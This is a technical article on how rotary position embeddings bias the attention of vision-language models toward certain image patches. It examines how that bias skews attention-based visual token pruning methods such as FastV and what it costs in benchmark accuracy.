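M-RoPE weakens the predicted bias but doesn't remove it. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a scheme using one set of position numbers for all attention can remove the bias completely only if it tells the model nothing about how the patches are arranged relative to each other. The paper calls text-to-image attention spatially neutral if a text token's rotation relative to every patch of an image is the same. Two patches with identical content then receive identical scores wherever they are. The rotation between two patches is found by undoing the first patch's rotation relative to the text and then applying the second's. If the two are equal, they cancel, leaving no rotation between the patches to encode their relative positions.

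Circle-RoPE is designed to keep position from favoring some image patches over others. In the three-dimensional space of time, height and width, text tokens lie on the diagonal. Circle-RoPE places the patches on a ring around that diagonal, so that all of them are about equally far from any given text token. But each rotary plane uses the offset along one axis, not the straight-line distance, and those offsets still differ around the ring. Patches at equal distances can therefore get different rotations, and attention may still favor some of them.

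The proof no longer applies if visual tokens have one set of positions when text attends to them and another when they attend to each other. Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-VL, giving the whole image a single position when text attends to it, and the model's averages on general benchmarks changed by at most 0.4 points. Those benchmarks were run with all visual tokens present, so they don't measure how the ranking of patches changed.

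Two schemes in their survey, IL-RoPE and Omni-RoPE, could reverse the bias because they set the height and width indices of text tokens to zero. If the image's rows are counted from zero at the top, the top row is at distance 0 from every text token and the bottom row of a 24-row image is at distance 23, however long the question is. Under the idealized curve, attention would favor the top. With M-RoPE's split of planes, the drop from the top row to the bottom row would be 0.01 with a base of 1,000,000, but 0.13 with a base of 10,000.

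### Smaller steps between visual tokens

Another approach keeps the tokens in a single sequence and shrinks the distances. V2PE, which InternVL3 adopted, gives visual tokens variable position steps smaller than those of text, as *RIG-RoPE* describes it. If each visual token advances the position by *s* instead of 1, the 576 tokens of the example span 575*s* positions. With the last prompt token 50 places after the image, the trend drop from the last visual token to the first is

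$$\frac{\ln(1 + 575s/50)}{\ln b}$$

With a base of 1,000,000, a step of 1/4 gives a drop of 0.10, a step of 1/16 gives 0.04 and a step of 1/256 gives 0.003. The drop at 1/16 is roughly the same as with M-RoPE. The direction is the same as for 1D RoPE because the order of the patches hasn't changed. Very small steps nearly eliminate the drop, but they have the drawback Liu and colleagues identified, which is that the rotations become nearly the same for neighboring patches as for distant ones.

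### Orderings that put the center last

Two schemes designed to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes objects that aren't in the image, number the patches from the outside in. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024), patches on the same square ring share a position number, so a 24 × 24 grid of patches needs only 12 numbers. The distances in the example run from 50 at the center to 61 at the edge, and the trend drop is 0.02 with LLaVA's base of 10,000.

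*MCA-LLaVA*, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a Manhattan distance, so a patch's index is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the nearest corner. The index ranges from 0 at the corners to 22 at the four central patches. The distances run from 50 to 72, with a trend drop of 0.04. Both schemes predict a preference for the center and leave top and bottom equal. Both also change the causal mask to fit the new order, so that central patches can attend to outer ones, and require retraining the model.

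Before building their scheme, Xing and colleagues tested how patch order affects answers. They trained one model with raster order and another with the order reversed, so that the top-left patch came last. They then cut objects out of photographs, pasted them at different places on a template image and asked each model whether the object was there. The raster model did better with objects in the lower part of the image, and the reversed model with objects in the upper part. With the object in the top-left corner, the raster model gave 1,013 correct answers and the reversed model 1,226. In the bottom-right corner, the counts were 1,154 for the raster model and 1,091 for the reversed model.

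The advantage therefore depends on token order and not only on what photographs usually show at the bottom. But reversing the tokens also reverses which patches can attend to which under the causal mask, and the test can't separate this from the change in rotary distance. The pattern also doesn't follow the curve closely, since the raster model did worse with objects in the bottom row, which is nearest to the question, than with objects a row or two higher.

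An ablation in *MCA-LLaVA* compares several orders on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects are in an image. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 79.3 for raster order, 76.1 for reversed raster order, 85.9 for concentric order and 86.0 for Manhattan positions. Reversing the Manhattan positions, so that the center came first, lowered the score to 80.8. The reversed version has the same 23 index values, so shorter distances can't explain the whole gain, and having the center of the image near the text seems to help.

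However, the size of the gain is doubtful. Cho and colleagues list a POPE score of 85.9 for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B. Even within *MCA-LLaVA*, the baseline rises from 79.3 to 84.9 when the model searches over several candidate answers instead of always taking the most likely next word. Comparing the two Manhattan versions is more informative than comparing with the baseline.

### Tiled images

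Some models cut a large image into tiles, encode each tile separately and add a thumbnail, a reduced copy of the whole image. The order of the pieces then matters more than height within the image. Suppose there are four tiles in a 2 × 2 arrangement and a thumbnail, each with 576 tokens, and the model flattens each piece separately and puts the thumbnail last. Under 1D RoPE, the distances from the last prompt token in the usual example are:

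- thumbnail: 50 to 625
- bottom-right tile: 626 to 1,201
- bottom-left tile: 1,202 to 1,777
- top-right tile: 1,778 to 2,353
- top-left tile: 2,354 to 2,929

By the trend alone, every thumbnail patch ranks above every tile patch. A pruning method that followed this ranking would keep the coarse copy and discard the detail in the tiles. Later patches are also no longer always lower in the image. For example, the top row of the top-right tile is closer to the question in the sequence than the bottom row of the top-left tile, which lies halfway down the image.

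The prediction changes with the layout. If the thumbnail comes first, it is furthest from the question and most likely to be dropped. If the model reassembles the tiles into one large grid before flattening it, the preference for the bottom of the image returns. A map of retained tokens from a tiled model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's layout, and averaging over the tiles could hide a strong preference for late tokens.

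### Attention without rotation

Some vision-language models keep the image out of the text sequence and use separate cross-attention layers to let text tokens attend to image features. If neither the queries nor the image keys in these layers are rotated, the distance in every cosine of the logit formula is zero, and the mean-cosine curve stays at 1 for all patches. The rotary explanation then predicts no bias. It also predicts none in layers without position encoding, which some language models mix with rotary layers. For a pruning method that ranks tokens at a single layer, the prediction depends on whether that layer uses rotation.

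The scores can still depend on position in either case. The vision encoder's own position information can reach the keys as part of their content. Where the image is part of the sequence, the causal mask also treats early and late tokens differently. But distance decay can't arise in these layers, so a clear bias there would have to come from the encoder or the mask.

### The predictions side by side

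The figures in the table are predictions of the idealized curve, not measurements. They assume a 24 × 24 image (except in the tiled case) and a last prompt token 50 places after the largest index. The drop is how far the curve falls from the most favored patches to the least favored. It comes from the exact sum over planes for M-RoPE with separate blocks and for the scheme with zero text coordinates, and from the trend formula for the other rotary schemes.

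| Scheme | Distances within the image | Predicted preference | Drop, base 1,000,000 | Drop, base 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D RoPE, raster order | 50–625 | Bottom | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| M-RoPE, separate blocks | 50–73 on each spatial axis | Bottom, no difference between left and right | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| M-RoPE, interleaved | 50–73 on each spatial axis | Slightly bottom and right, but oscillations are larger | 0.01 per axis | 0.01 per axis |
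| Text height and width set to zero | 0–23 on each spatial axis | Top | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Steps of 1/4 (V2PE) | 50–194 | Bottom | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Steps of 1/16 (V2PE) | 50–86 | Bottom | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Manhattan positions | 50–72 | Center | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Concentric order | 50–61 | Center | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Four tiles, thumbnail last, 1D RoPE | 50–2,929 | Thumbnail, then the bottom-right tile | 0.29 | 0.44 |
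| Cross-attention or layers without rotation | None | None from rotation | 0 | 0 |

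## Where the retained tokens lie in models with one-dimensional positions

Under 1D RoPE, the mean-cosine curve predicts that attention-based pruning will favor the bottom of the image, but only if queries and keys are aligned. Several groups have checked where the retained tokens lie in trained models by running FastV or a similar method on many image-text pairs, recording which visual tokens it kept, and averaging the results by position. Most of this work uses LLaVA-1.5 or a similar model built on Llama 2 7B, with 1D RoPE and raster order.

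### How far down the image

Endo and colleagues dropped 75 per cent of the visual tokens after layer 3 on twelve benchmarks, and the retained tokens lay on average 80.7 per cent of the way down the image. Their model's vision encoder, SigLIP, produces a 27 × 27 grid of visual tokens. Four of the benchmarks test localization, where the model must give the bounding box of a described object, and the rest test open-ended question answering and narrower skills such as counting.

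An unbiased selection of tokens would give an average of 50 per cent. Keeping only the bottom quarter of the image would give 87.5 per cent, the highest average possible at this pruning ratio. The observed figure is about four fifths of the way from no bias to the strongest possible bias.

Different distributions of the retained tokens could give this average. For example, 86 per cent of them could have come from the bottom quarter of the image, with the others spread evenly over the rest. The top half would then have kept about 17 of its 365 tokens. The average would be the same if all the retained tokens were spread evenly over the bottom 39 per cent, but the top half would then have kept none.

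Endo and colleagues also ran a chi-square test, which rejected an even spread of retained tokens over the image's height at the 5 per cent level. The p-value is much weaker evidence than the size of the shift. The test assumes independent observations, which tokens from the same image are not, and with so many tokens it would reject even a very slight unevenness.

### Other samples and tasks

In *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 random image-text pairs from its instruction-tuning data and dropped 75 per cent of the visual tokens after layer 2. Later tokens were kept more often, and the selection frequency at each position was closely related to the average attention there. The paper then proposes VisPruner, which selects tokens without using the text. The team's 2025 conference slides plot the average attention at each position on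 a scale marked from 0.0005 to 0.0025 per token.

In *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) did a similar analysis of FastV on 8,910 POPE samples. Tokens near the end of the image sequence again received much more attention, and FastV retained them far more often. This sample is larger but less varied, because POPE has only one kind of question.

A comparison between tasks gives some evidence that the pattern doesn't come from the questions. Luan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models*, used 1,000 samples from Nocaps, a captioning benchmark, and TextVQA. A caption depends on the whole scene, while a TextVQA answer often depends on a small area containing text. Yet at any given layer, the average attention had almost the same shape for both tasks and was highest at the end of the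 image sequence.

Averaging over many samples removes most of what is specific to each image, so some similarity is expected. The two tasks share a positional pattern, but the comparison doesn't measure how large that pattern is relative to the differences between patches within one image.

Zou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Chase "Highlighted Tokens" in MLLMs*, also found a stable pattern across tasks, but attention was higher at both the beginning and the end of the sequence, so FastV favored the top and bottom of the image over the middle. Distance decay alone would not favor the top. One possible reason for the difference is the blank padding that LLaVA-1.5 adds above and below wide images, which can also attract attention.

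Pathak and Han give an example of how a preference for the bottom of the image can lead to a wrong answer. They asked a model how many cars were in a parking lot, with FastV keeping 128 tokens. The retained patches were mostly at the bottom, and the model missed a third car in the distance. Distant objects are usually higher in the frame in a photograph taken from the ground, so they are among the first to be pruned. This is a single example chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

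### An exponential measure of the bias

Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on attention debiasing, measured the strength of the bias in LLaVA-1.5 by fitting an exponential curve along the image sequence:

$$f(x) = \mu e^{\sigma x}, \qquad x = i/L$$

Here *i* is the index of a visual token and *L* is the number of visual tokens, so *x* runs from about 0 at the top left of the image to 1 at the bottom right. The constant μ sets the overall level, and σ is the slope, which is zero when there is no trend and positive when later tokens have higher values. The value at the end of the curve is $e^\sigma$ times the value at the start.

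For each pruning method and benchmark, they fitted the curve to the average attention at each position to get the attention slope. They then fitted it to how often the method retains the token at each position to get the selection slope.

For FastV on VQAv2, a set of open-ended questions about photographs, the attention slope was 0.91 and the selection slope was 2.56. On the fitted curves, the last visual token receives about 2.5 times the attention of the first but is selected about 13 times as often. If FastV keeps 128 of the 576 tokens, as in most of Zhao and colleagues' tests, the fitted selection frequency rises from about 5 per cent at the first token to about 62 per cent at the last.

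They made the same measurements for PyramidDrop, SparseVLM and HiMAP. HiMAP prunes in stages. In shallow layers it ranks visual tokens by the attention they receive from the text, and in deeper layers by attention among the visual tokens. Each cell below gives the attention slope, then the selection slope.

| Benchmark | FastV | PyramidDrop | SparseVLM | HiMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.91 / 2.56 | 1.29 / 2.48 | 1.37 / 2.00 | 0.99 / 2.90 |
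| ScienceQA | 0.70 / 1.55 | 1.25 / 1.60 | 1.44 / 1.42 | 0.80 / 2.00 |
| POPE | 0.96 / 2.73 | 1.45 / 2.51 | 1.52 / 2.07 | 1.00 / 3.06 |
| MME | 0.80 / 2.07 | 1.07 / 2.06 | 1.12 / 1.66 | 0.94 / 2.39 |

All the slopes are positive, and in 15 of the 16 cases the selection slope is larger than the attention slope. The exception is SparseVLM on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, where the two are nearly equal. Across the table, the last token gets 2 to 4.6 times as much attention as the first and is 4 to 21 times as likely to be selected.

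The selection slopes can also be compared with Endo and colleagues' figure. If selection frequency follows the exponential curve, the average position of the retained tokens is

$$\frac{1}{1-e^{-\sigma}} - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

A slope of 2.56 puts the average position 69 per cent of the way along the sequence, and the largest slope in the table, 3.06, puts it at 72 per cent. Because the tokens are in raster order, these figures are nearly the same as the distance down the image. Both studies find a clear preference for the bottom, but it is much stronger in Endo and colleagues' model. They used a different vision encoder, different benchmarks and a slightly later pruning layer, any of which could account for the gap.

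An exponential is also a rather crude description of the pattern. It can't represent the higher attention at both ends that Zou and colleagues saw. It also rises by the same factor with every step along the sequence, whereas the mean-cosine curve predicts a much steeper rise near the bottom of the image than near the top. The fitted slope alone is therefore weak evidence for distance decay. With a 50-token question, the trend formula would reproduce FastV's attention slope of 0.91 if a fully aligned query and key had a logit of about 3.4 at distance zero. But that logit is a free parameter, so the formula could match almost any positive slope.

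### Why ranking amplifies a mild slope

Suppose an image has 100 patches in its top half and 100 in its bottom half, and the method keeps the 50 with the highest scores. In each half, the patches' content alone would give scores spread evenly from 90 to 110. Position then raises every score in the bottom half by 10 per cent, so they run from 99 to 121.

With a 10 per cent advantage in attention, half of the bottom patches score above 110, the highest score in the top half. The method therefore keeps these 50 patches and none from the top half.

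The result changes if the patches differ more in content. Suppose the scores from content alone run from 50 to 150, and position again adds 10 per cent in the bottom half:

| Scores from content alone | Kept from top half | Kept from bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 0 | 50 |
| 50 to 150 | 19 | 31 |

The positional advantage is the same in both cases, but in the second, many patches in the top half have enough content to overcome it. The amplification therefore depends on the size of the positional slope relative to the differences in content.

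The size of the positional effect relative to the content effect can be estimated roughly for FastV on VQAv2. The estimate assumes that each token's attention is a positional factor times a content factor, that the logarithm of the content factor follows a normal distribution with the same spread at every position, and that FastV keeps 128 tokens. For an attention slope of 0.91 to produce a selection slope of 2.56, the positional effect from the top of the image to the bottom must be a little over two standard deviations of the content effect. A patch at the top would then need an unusually high content factor to match an average patch at the bottom. The estimate depends on the assumed distribution, but it shows how a moderate trend in attention can dominate the selection.

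On all four benchmarks, SparseVLM has the largest attention slope but the smallest selection slope. The content differences may also explain this, since the prompt words SparseVLM selects as raters may separate relevant patches from irrelevant ones more clearly. Pruning in several stages could contribute too, although PyramidDrop and HiMAP also prune in stages and have larger selection slopes.

### Weaker selection bias in deeper layers

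Endo and colleagues repeated their analysis with pruning after layers 8, 16 and 24. Their maps show that the preference for the bottom of the image weakens at these later layers. In their localization example, the retained tokens are also concentrated around the described object, which is not the case when pruning follows layer 3.

At each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues took the quarter of the visual tokens that received the most attention and counted how many came from each quarter of the sequence. Without position bias, each quarter of the sequence would supply about 25 per cent. Later tokens were overrepresented from the first layer on. The bias was strongest in the shallow layers and weakened beyond about the tenth.

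The average attention changes less with depth. Zhang and colleagues plot it for all 32 layers in their supplement and report that it rises toward the end of the image sequence in every layer. Luan and colleagues found that its shape changed only slightly from layer to layer and that the same positions received the most attention.

These findings are consistent with each other if score differences due to image content grow with depth while some positional slope remains. Average attention can then still rise toward the bottom of the image, while some patches higher up score high enough to be retained, as in the second row of the numerical example. The attention maps in the PyramidDrop paper, which sharpen in the middle layers, support this explanation. A firmer test would measure the positional slope and the spread of scores within each image at every layer.

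The usual explanation for the layer pattern is instead that shallow layers put more emphasis on short distances than deeper layers do. Endo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both cite work on text-only models that behave this way, and Endo and colleagues predict that vision-language models do the same. If that prediction is right, the positional slope itself should shrink with depth. This explanation and the previous one could both be true, and both imply that the bias is strongest in the early layers, where pruning would save the most computation.

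In their supplement, Zhang and colleagues report that the rise toward later tokens appears in attention from the question's tokens, from other visual tokens and from all tokens together, as well as from the last prompt token. Switching from the last token to a broader average therefore wouldn't obviously remove the bias. The rise in attention from all tokens together is surprising, because more tokens can attend to the early patches than to the late ones.

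Second, attention patterns in the first two layers look clearly different from those in the other thirty. FastV usually takes its scores at layer 2, right at this boundary, while Endo and colleagues used layer 3. Results from the two settings may therefore differ mainly because of the choice of layer rather than the encoder or the benchmarks.

### Other explanations for the same maps

All of these studies record where the retained tokens lie, but none changes the cause of the pattern. The retained tokens may lie low in the image partly because of what photographs show. The top of an outdoor photograph is often sky, while people, vehicles and furniture stand on the ground, so a score that responded only to content could still favor the lower half of the image.

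Luan and colleagues argue against this, saying that the important part of an image is usually near its center. Zhang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They found that, in the shallow layers, tokens from the middle of the image supported better answers than those from the bottom. However, both arguments concern which patches are useful, and a patch can attract attention because of its content, such as a strong texture, without helping to answer the question.

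The differences between benchmarks show that position alone doesn't determine the selection. FastV's selection slope is 2.73 on POPE but 1.55 on ScienceQA, whose images are illustrations for school questions. Longer questions could also lower the slope, since they should flatten distance decay. FastV's attention slope is lowest on ScienceQA, at 0.70, but PyramidDrop's is lower on MME than on ScienceQA, and SparseVLM's is higher on ScienceQA than on VQAv2. Comparing short and long questions about the same images would test the effect of question length much more cleanly.

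Padding, the causal mask and a learned preference for recent tokens could each produce a similar pattern. Padding can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues still found a preference for the lower regions in square images, which need no padding. The causal mask and the learned preference are harder to separate from rotary distance, since all three depend on token order.

Turning the images upside down before encoding them would help separate the effect of content from that of token order. If the preference came from what the patches show, the retained tokens should move to the top of the input along with the ground. If it came from token order, they should stay at the bottom, which would now show the sky. Upside-down photographs are unfamiliar to the vision encoder, which could skew the result, and even a clear result wouldn't show whether the order matters through RoPE, the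 mask or training.

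## What the bias costs in task accuracy

Losing most of the top of the image reduces accuracy only a little on most benchmarks but eliminates nearly all of it on a few. Endo and colleagues measured this with FastV dropping 75 per cent of the visual tokens after layer 3, the same setting they used to map the retained tokens. The last column gives the loss as a share of the unpruned model's score.

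| Benchmark | What it tests | Unpruned | FastV | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSR | True or false statements about spatial relations | 63.3 | 63.3 | 0.1% |
| AI2D | Science diagrams | 54.3 | 52.4 | 3.5% |
| TallyQA | Counting | 59.3 | 57.1 | 3.7% |
| POPE | Presence of objects | 87.4 | 83.2 | 4.8% |
| VizWiz | General questions | 59.3 | 56.3 | 5.1% |
| GQA | Spatial reasoning | 63.3 | 58.4 | 7.7% |
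| VQAv2 | General questions | 78.9 | 72.7 | 7.9% |
| TextVQA | Writing in images | 54.9 | 31.8 | 42.0% |
| OCID-Ref | Localization in cluttered scenes | 40.7 | 5.7 | 86.0% |
| RefCOCO | Localization, short descriptions | 60.9 | 6.7 | 88.9% |
| RefCOCO+ | Localization by appearance | 55.0 | 6.1 | 88.9% |
| RefCOCOg | Localization, long descriptions | 56.3 | 5.1 | 91.0% |

Localization accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of tokens dropped. At *R* = 50 per cent, the average loss was 45 per cent, about what one would expect if the model could find only objects in the part of the image it keeps.

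Earlier papers reported much smaller losses on TextVQA. Endo and colleagues point out that those papers included the output of a text-recognition system in the prompt, so the model could often get the answer from that text without using the image. In their own tests, they left that text out of the prompt.

The near-total loss on localization also depends on the model. FastV averaged 27.2 on the four localization benchmarks with a different vision encoder that combines DINOv2 and SigLIP, compared with 5.9 in the main experiment.

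### Why most scores survive

Endo and colleagues considered two explanations for the small losses on the other benchmarks. Later tokens can attend to earlier ones, so the first three layers might copy information from the top of the image into tokens that remain after pruning. Alternatively, the benchmarks might need so little visual detail that the bottom of the image is usually enough.

To decide between them, they recorded which tokens FastV kept for each example, then reran the model with all the others removed before the language model started, so that no information could pass from the discarded tokens to the rest. Accuracy fell little or not at all on any of the benchmarks, so it didn't depend much on what the first three layers had copied from the discarded tokens.

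This result also limits Chen and colleagues' explanation of FastV's success, which is that shallow layers gather the image's content into a few anchor tokens. The anchors may still collect information from the retained patches, but if they had also collected much useful information from the discarded ones, the second run should have done clearly worse.

As a control, Endo and colleagues removed the image. Accuracy dropped substantially on most benchmarks, but not on VizWiz or AI2D. Most of these benchmarks therefore require an image, but a rather poor selection of patches is enough. Comparing scores with and without the image, a common check on whether a benchmark tests vision, would not reveal this.

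A small accuracy loss on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the pruning method kept the important tokens. Comparing FastV with methods that don't estimate token importance is more informative.

### Random choice, pooling and windows

Wen and colleagues made this comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B with eight benchmarks, none of which tests localization. Their pooling baseline averages neighboring tokens at the second layer of the language model. "Window FastV" divides the image into windows and keeps a fixed number of tokens from each, using FastV's score only to rank tokens within a window. "Reversed FastV" keeps the tokens with the lowest scores. The figures are averages relative to the unpruned model.

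| Method | 144 tokens kept | 64 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 96.4% | 87.6% |
| Random choice | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| SparseVLM | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| Window FastV | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| FastV | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Reversed FastV | 70.8% | 61.8% |

FastV is about 5 points behind random choice with 144 tokens and 11 points behind with 64. In Chen and colleagues' own ablation, which kept half the tokens, FastV was slightly ahead of random choice on two other benchmarks. A poor ranking seems to do more harm when fewer tokens are kept, presumably because a method that keeps half of them can choose many badly and still retain enough useful ones.

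The gap between FastV and random choice varies widely across benchmarks. At 144 tokens, about half of FastV's average deficit comes from the Chinese version of MMBench, a general multiple-choice test, where FastV scores 42.1 and random choice 54.1. Another fifth comes from POPE (71.8 against 79.4). On TextVQA, FastV scores higher than random choice (53.6 against 51.7).

The quota per window recovers 3.4 points at 144 tokens and 9 points at 64. Wen and colleagues take this to confirm that position bias was lowering FastV's accuracy and that an even spread of tokens is better. But at 144 tokens, more than 90 per cent of the gain comes from POPE and the Chinese MMBench, and the TextVQA score falls from 53.6 to 50.8. The 64-token result is more convincing because accuracy rises on six of the eight benchmarks.

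Window FastV also stays about 2 points behind random choice at both budgets. When each part of the image keeps a fixed number of tokens, picking them by attention is no better on average than picking them at random. Position could still affect this result, since the score may favor the lower rows of each window, but distances within a window are much smaller than across the image.

### What the reversed ranking adds

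Despite these results, the attention score is related to how useful a token is. At 144 tokens, reversed FastV, which keeps the lowest-scoring tokens, is 24 points below random choice and 19 points below ordinary FastV. If the score were unrelated to usefulness, those tokens would on average do as well as a random sample.

Position bias may explain some of this gap. If a score favors the bottom of the image, reversing it favors the top, where photographs often show sky or a blank wall. The reversed ranking also keeps the tokens that the model attends to least, so the image may have less influence on the answer whatever those tokens contain. The result shows that the score separates tokens the model can use from tokens it can't, but not how much of that separation comes from matching patches to the question.

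Visual Haystack gives a better idea of how much the question helps to rank tokens, because the task depends heavily on the question's wording. The model has to find the right image among several from a description and then decide whether it contains a certain object. Wen and colleagues dropped 77.8 per cent of the visual tokens and compared FastV with random choice and with a variant that ranks tokens by attention from the last visual token, which comes before the question and so can't be affected by it. With three input images, FastV scored 58.3 per cent, the variant 55.8 and random choice 55.6. The question seems to improve the ranking, but only slightly, and with two input images random choice scored about a point higher than FastV. The reported margins of error are around 1.5 points.

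FastV's score contains some useful information, but its selections are still worse than random ones on most of these benchmarks. This can happen because neighboring patches tend to show the same thing, so a set of tokens can be poor even if each token is fairly good. A hundred patches from the bottom of a street scene may all show the road, while a hundred scattered patches will probably include some from every large object.

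### The accuracy of different bands

Zhang and colleagues directly tested whether the patches that receive the most attention are the most useful. They kept only the tokens from one quarter of the sequence at a time and averaged LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on GQA, TextVQA, POPE and MME. In raster order, each quarter is a horizontal band six rows high, so each selection has 144 tokens and the same shape. This makes the comparison fairer than the one between FastV and random selection.

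Keeping central tokens gave higher accuracy than keeping late ones in the shallow layers, and the difference shrank beyond the tenth layer. This is good evidence that, on these four benchmarks, shallow-layer attention scores are too high for tokens from the bottom of the image.

Padding probably explains part of the center's advantage. For a photograph with the common 4:3 shape, LLaVA-1.5's padding fills three of the 24 rows at the top and three at the bottom, so half of the bottom band contains no image. The bias toward late tokens therefore wastes part of the token budget on padding, but this harm would be smaller for images that are already square.

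### How much FastV's reported accuracy varies

Published scores for FastV differ so much that comparisons between papers are unreliable. With 64 image tokens kept on LLaVA-1.5-7B, FastV's POPE score is 58.6 in Wen et al., 48.0 in Zhang et al., 36.1 in Cho et al. and 23.0 in *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025). This 36-point range is three times the gap on POPE between FastV and choosing tokens at random at this budget.

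One possible reason is that "64 tokens" has more than one meaning. Wu and colleagues describe a budget of 64 as an average number of retained tokens. If they average over all 32 layers and FastV prunes after layer 2, only about 30 tokens remain for the other 30 layers. Another possible reason is the surviving tokens' position numbers.

### Position numbers after pruning

After pruning, the surviving tokens can keep their original position numbers, with gaps where tokens are missing, or the program can renumber them consecutively. Endo and colleagues say that FastV keeps the original numbers, while Cho and colleagues list it among the methods that renumber. This choice can destroy localization accuracy even if the selection of tokens is good.

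Endo and colleagues showed that position numbers matter by shuffling them among the visual tokens, so the model still had every patch but with wrong information about where it belonged. Average localization accuracy fell from 53.2 to 8.0, close to FastV's 5.9. Accuracy on GQA, which is supposed to test spatial reasoning, fell only from 63.3 to 60.3.

Endo and colleagues also tested FasterVLM and VisionZip, which select tokens by attention inside the vision encoder. These methods don't use attention from the text, so they can't have the position bias of last-token attention. They still scored only 5.7 and 8.5 on localization, which the researchers attribute to lost position information. Poor localization therefore doesn't by itself show that token selection is biased. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (2025) likewise reports that misaligned position numbers in LLaVA had little effect on GQA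 but sharply lowered accuracy on RefCOCO.

In *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of how tokens are numbered from the effect of which tokens are kept. They ran each of several pruning methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B with both kinds of numbering, keeping 128 tokens. OTPrune, DivPrune and CDPruner prune tokens before they reach the language model and aim to keep a varied or representative set. The MME figures are for the perception part of the benchmark.

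| Method | RefCOCO, original numbers | RefCOCO, renumbered | MME, original numbers | MME, renumbered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 7.1 | 1.0 | 1,247 | 1,240 |
| OTPrune | 21.3 | 3.1 | 1,325 | 1,370 |
| DivPrune | 38.6 | 4.2 | 1,146 | 1,364 |
| CDPruner | 44.4 | 5.4 | 1,151 | 1,340 |
| Unpruned model | 55.0 | – | 1,347 | – |

All four methods fail at localization when the tokens left after pruning are renumbered, and the differences between them nearly disappear. If the tokens keep their original numbers, CDPruner retains about four fifths of the unpruned accuracy, while FastV retains about an eighth. Renumbering the tokens in an evaluation would therefore hide most of the accuracy lost through FastV's selection.

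*Nüwa* (2026) attributes the localization losses of pruned models mainly to a missing global frame of reference, which a method can restore by preserving position information. This explanation fits the results for DivPrune and CDPruner well, but not those for FastV, which loses most of its localization accuracy even with the original position numbers.

On MME, renumbering the surviving tokens helps the three methods that prune before the language model. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance decay, in which the model attends less to the surviving tokens because their original numbers place them far from the text. Cho and colleagues found a similar effect with HoloV, which prunes without using the question. At 64 tokens, switching from renumbered to original positions lowered its average from 92.2 to 90.6 per cent of the unpruned model's. Their eight benchmarks include no localization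 task, so the average reflects the accuracy lost by keeping the original numbers but not the main benefit of keeping them.

Renumbering the tokens hardly changes FastV's MME score. FastV runs its first layers on the full sequence, and most of the tokens it keeps are already close to the text, so renumbering shortens that distance less.

Wang and colleagues renumbered the tokens in every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, then restored the original numbers in one layer at a time. Localization accuracy rose sharply when the restored layer was between about the 7th and the 21st, and hardly at all when it was later. FastV prunes after layer 2 or 3, so the patches it discards are missing from the layers where correct positions matter most for locating objects.

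### Localization with evenly spread tokens

Spreading the retained tokens evenly across the image recovers less than half of the localization accuracy lost with FastV, which suggests that position bias is not the whole problem. Endo and colleagues tested a regular grid that keeps every second token in each direction after layer 3, or 196 of the 729, slightly more than FastV keeps. The grid scored 28.0 on localization, compared with 5.9 for FastV and 53.2 without pruning. On TextVQA, the scores were 41.4 with the grid, 31.8 with FastV and 54.9 without pruning.

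By this measure, about half of FastV's localization loss would also have occurred with a grid of evenly spaced tokens. The other half occurs because FastV chooses worse tokens than the grid does. With the DINOv2 and SigLIP encoder, the grid's lead over FastV shrinks from 22 points to 11.

Wen and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from even coverage. When they dropped 77.8 per cent of the tokens, average accuracy over eight test sets from the RefCOCO family was 18.8 for FastV, 20.2 for window FastV, 22.7 for pooling and 23.2 for random choice. The unpruned model averaged 57.8, so FastV kept about a third of the original accuracy. The paper mislabels these averages as percentages of the unpruned model's performance, which would mean FastV kept only about a fifth.

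The small differences may also be due to chance. Nearly every score in this comparison corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 101, which suggests that each test set had about a hundred examples. With roughly 800 examples in total, the 1.4-point gap between FastV and its window version is very weak evidence of a real difference. The 4-point lead of random choice is more likely to be real, but the evidence is far from conclusive.

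### Why depth complicates the comparison

Position bias weakens in deeper layers, so one might expect attention-based pruning to gain on random choice there. Wu and colleagues found the opposite. They measured a token's information by how much it helps the model give the right answer when it is the only visual token left. For token *k* at layer *i*, this is

$$I_i(k) = p_i(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{text and token } k) - p_i(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{text only})$$

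where the probabilities are those of the first word of the correct answer, or part of a word, when the other visual tokens are missing from layer *i* onward.

On 200 examples from MME, most of the pruning methods tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B kept more information than random choice in layers 1 to 7. The gap narrowed after layer 10, and from layer 14 random choice kept more than any of them. By layer 16, the information had dropped to nearly zero everywhere in the image. Removing every visual token at that layer left the MME score close to that of the unpruned model. On TextVQA, the model needed its visual tokens until about layer 24.

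A pruning method may therefore perform no better than random choice in deep layers simply because visual tokens no longer matter much there. Endo and colleagues found that FastV loses little accuracy when it prunes after layer 16 or 24. The attention score improves with depth, but on some tasks even a bad selection would do little harm that late, so the small loss alone doesn't show that the score selects the right tokens.

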